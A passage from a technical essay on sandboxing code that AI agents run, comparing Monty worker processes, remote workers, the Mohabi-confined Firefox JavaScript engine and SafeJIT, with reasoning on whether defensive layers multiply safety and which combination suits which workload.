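When Monty first appeared, Willison quoted its developers as advertising start-up in single-digit microseconds. That figure was for an interpreter running inside the host's process. The table's figure is 0.8 ms because the interpreter runs in a separate process.

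According to Pydantic's *Worker execution (monty subprocess, monty-pool, Monty/AsyncMonty)*, scripts run in a separate worker process, so a stack overflow kills only the worker, and the pool replaces it. The host enforces deadlines by killing that one process, which works only if the worker never starts another program that would survive it. Pydantic therefore treats the ban on starting other programs as part of the sandbox.

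The host must also protect itself from the worker's messages. Pydantic limits each message to 256 MiB, but a list of very small values takes up about 22 times as much memory once decoded. A message within the limit could use several gigabytes, so the host stops decoding when the decoded data reaches 1 GiB.

The worker's empty environment keeps access keys out of its memory. But the worker still runs with the application's rights on the same machine, so escaped code could open any file the application can open, including one that holds keys. Also, unless the developer gives the worker program's exact location, the library looks for it in several places, and someone who controls those places could substitute another program.

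Pydantic advises starting a new worker for every session when callers do not trust each other. This takes about 5 ms on Pydantic's Mac and about half that in a Linux container.

A *remote worker* runs on another machine, so code that escapes reaches that machine instead of the application's. Pydantic's commercial server runs each session in a new worker inside an otherwise empty container. In Pydantic's tests, with client and server on the same computer, a new session took 1.7 ms and ten commands took 5 ms. A real network would add delay to each command.

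Running the sandbox on a remote server also means that a host function can run twice. If the server shuts down while the host is answering an external call, the restored session may make the same call again. This is harmless for `get_temp` but serious for a function that sends money, so such functions need a way to detect repeated requests.

### Confining a whole JavaScript engine

Mohabi, the modified Firefox by Sharma and colleagues, combines the methods on a much larger scale. Its sandbox is a 256 GiB region that holds SpiderMonkey, including all its interpreters, just-in-time compilers and garbage collector. Arithmetic before each write keeps the address inside that region, much as in the 1993 system by Wahbe and colleagues.

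A verifier checks the engine's machine code when Firefox loads it, and checks each piece that the just-in-time compilers produce before the processor can run it. The sandbox therefore doesn't depend on the compilers being correct. In early prototypes, the verifier caught jumps that the developers had forgotten to confine.

Separating the engine from the browser was the difficult part, because the browser called the engine through more than 2,250 functions and shared data with it freely. When a script uses an object on a web page, the engine passes the browser a pointer, which a compromised engine could forge. Mohabi accepts the pointer only if a table outside the sandbox lists it with the right type.

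Without the sandbox, Firefox's trusted code includes about 784,000 lines of SpiderMonkey. With Mohabi, roughly 11,000 lines are trusted instead, mostly its runtime and verifier. Sharma and colleagues have not finished the checks on data passing from the engine to the browser. Finishing them will add trusted code, and until then an attacker could look for a missing check.

Mohabi lowered Firefox's score by 24.82% on JetStream, a JavaScript benchmark, and by 24.43% on Speedometer, which simulates the use of web applications. Turning off the just-in-time compilers lowered the Speedometer score by 53%, about twice as much, and attackers can still exploit flaws in the interpreter and the rest of the engine. The V8 sandbox has an overhead of about 1%, but researchers and attackers have found more than 150 bugs in it during its gradual introduction.

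Mohabi confines writes but allows the engine to read anything in its process. This is acceptable in Firefox because each site has its own process, which holds no other site's secrets. A host that keeps access keys in the same process would need to confine reads too, which Mohabi's tools can do. On a set of ordinary compiled programs, confining both reads and writes to a 4 GiB region added 6.6% overhead, and confining only writes to a large region added 5.9%.

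*SafeJIT* (2026) instead seeks speed through a just-in-time compiler that it proves correct down to the machine code. On x86-64 processors, its compiled code ran 2.6 to 9.3 times as fast as its own interpreter. On four small test programs, it also ran faster than V8 with V8's compiler turned off. Those programs are tiny compared with what a browser runs, so SafeJIT is closer to a demonstration than to a replacement for SpiderMonkey.

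### Whether layers multiply safety

People often defend such combinations with a multiplication. If an attacker has a 1% chance of defeating the interpreter and a 1% chance of defeating the WebAssembly runtime around it, the chance of defeating both is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. The general rule is less generous:

```
chance that both fail = chance that the first fails
                      × chance that the second fails once the first has failed
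```

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities gives the chance that both fail only if the failures are independent, which is doubtful. An attacker who has defeated one layer has shown unusual skill, resources or patience, and is more likely than most to defeat the next. The layers may also depend on the same software. For example, a worker process and a container around it both rely on the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw could defeat both.

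An over-broad external call such as `read_file` is the clearest case of a shared weakness, because every layer passes it along as an approved request. Let *c* be the chance that the host has made such a mistake, and *p* and *q* the chances that the two layers fail for independent reasons:

```
chance of an escape = c + (1 - c) × p × q
```

If the two layers and the host functions each have a 1% chance of failing, the total risk is 1.01%, about a hundred times the 0.01% chance that both layers fail. A third layer with the same 1% chance of failure would reduce the total only to about 1.0001%. Once there are two decent layers, reviewing the host functions is worth far more than adding another layer. Lovell likewise writes that the execution boundary "says nothing about what [the agent is] allowed to do".

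Dependence can also help the defender. Most Wasmtime advisories concern attacks in which the attacker supplies the WebAssembly module. When the module is an interpreter that the operator chose, the attacker supplies only a script. Even after taking over the interpreter's memory, the attacker cannot add WebAssembly instructions, so they can use a compiler bug only if the module already contains the instructions that trigger it. For example, the critical Cranelift flaw of April 2026 required a 64-bit memory, which a small interpreter does not need. A runtime is therefore probably harder to defeat from inside an interpreter than its list of flaws suggests.

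Nobody has measured *p*, *q* or *c* for any of these systems, so the percentages only illustrate the reasoning. Each layer also adds code that an attacker may be able to exploit, such as the code that handles messages between Monty's host and its workers. A layer is worth adding if it fails for different reasons from the others and reduces what escaped code can reach.

### Which combination suits which job

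*Short tool scripts* need a fast start and only a small part of the language. An interpreter suits them if it runs in a separate worker process that holds no secrets and has access only to narrow host functions. Monty fits if the model rarely uses features Monty lacks, and an interpreter inside WebAssembly fits if the operator would rather trust a widely tested runtime than a new interpreter. Running speed hardly matters, because the script spends nearly all its time waiting for tools.

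A slower start is worthwhile for heavy computation, because a container or small virtual machine runs Python's compiled libraries at close to full speed. Compiled WebAssembly suits a C or Rust program that needs no operating system. A system can also combine the two kinds of sandbox. *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for the workflow system Flyte, recommends Monty for scripts that only decide which tools to call, and containers for packages, files and data processing. A Monty script can start a large calculation through a host function, so Monty's slowdown affects only the few lines that Monty itself runs.

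Strangers sharing one machine need protection from each other as well as from the host. Each customer should have a separate process, which the operator replaces after every session. The workers should run separately from the application, in containers that hold no keys, so that code that escapes can reach as little as possible. A Monty worker needs about 2 MB plus whatever memory the script may use, so one machine can hold hundreds of them. Where customers' data is valuable enough to attract a serious attacker, a small virtual machine for each customer adds a boundary that does not rely on the shared kernel, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly.
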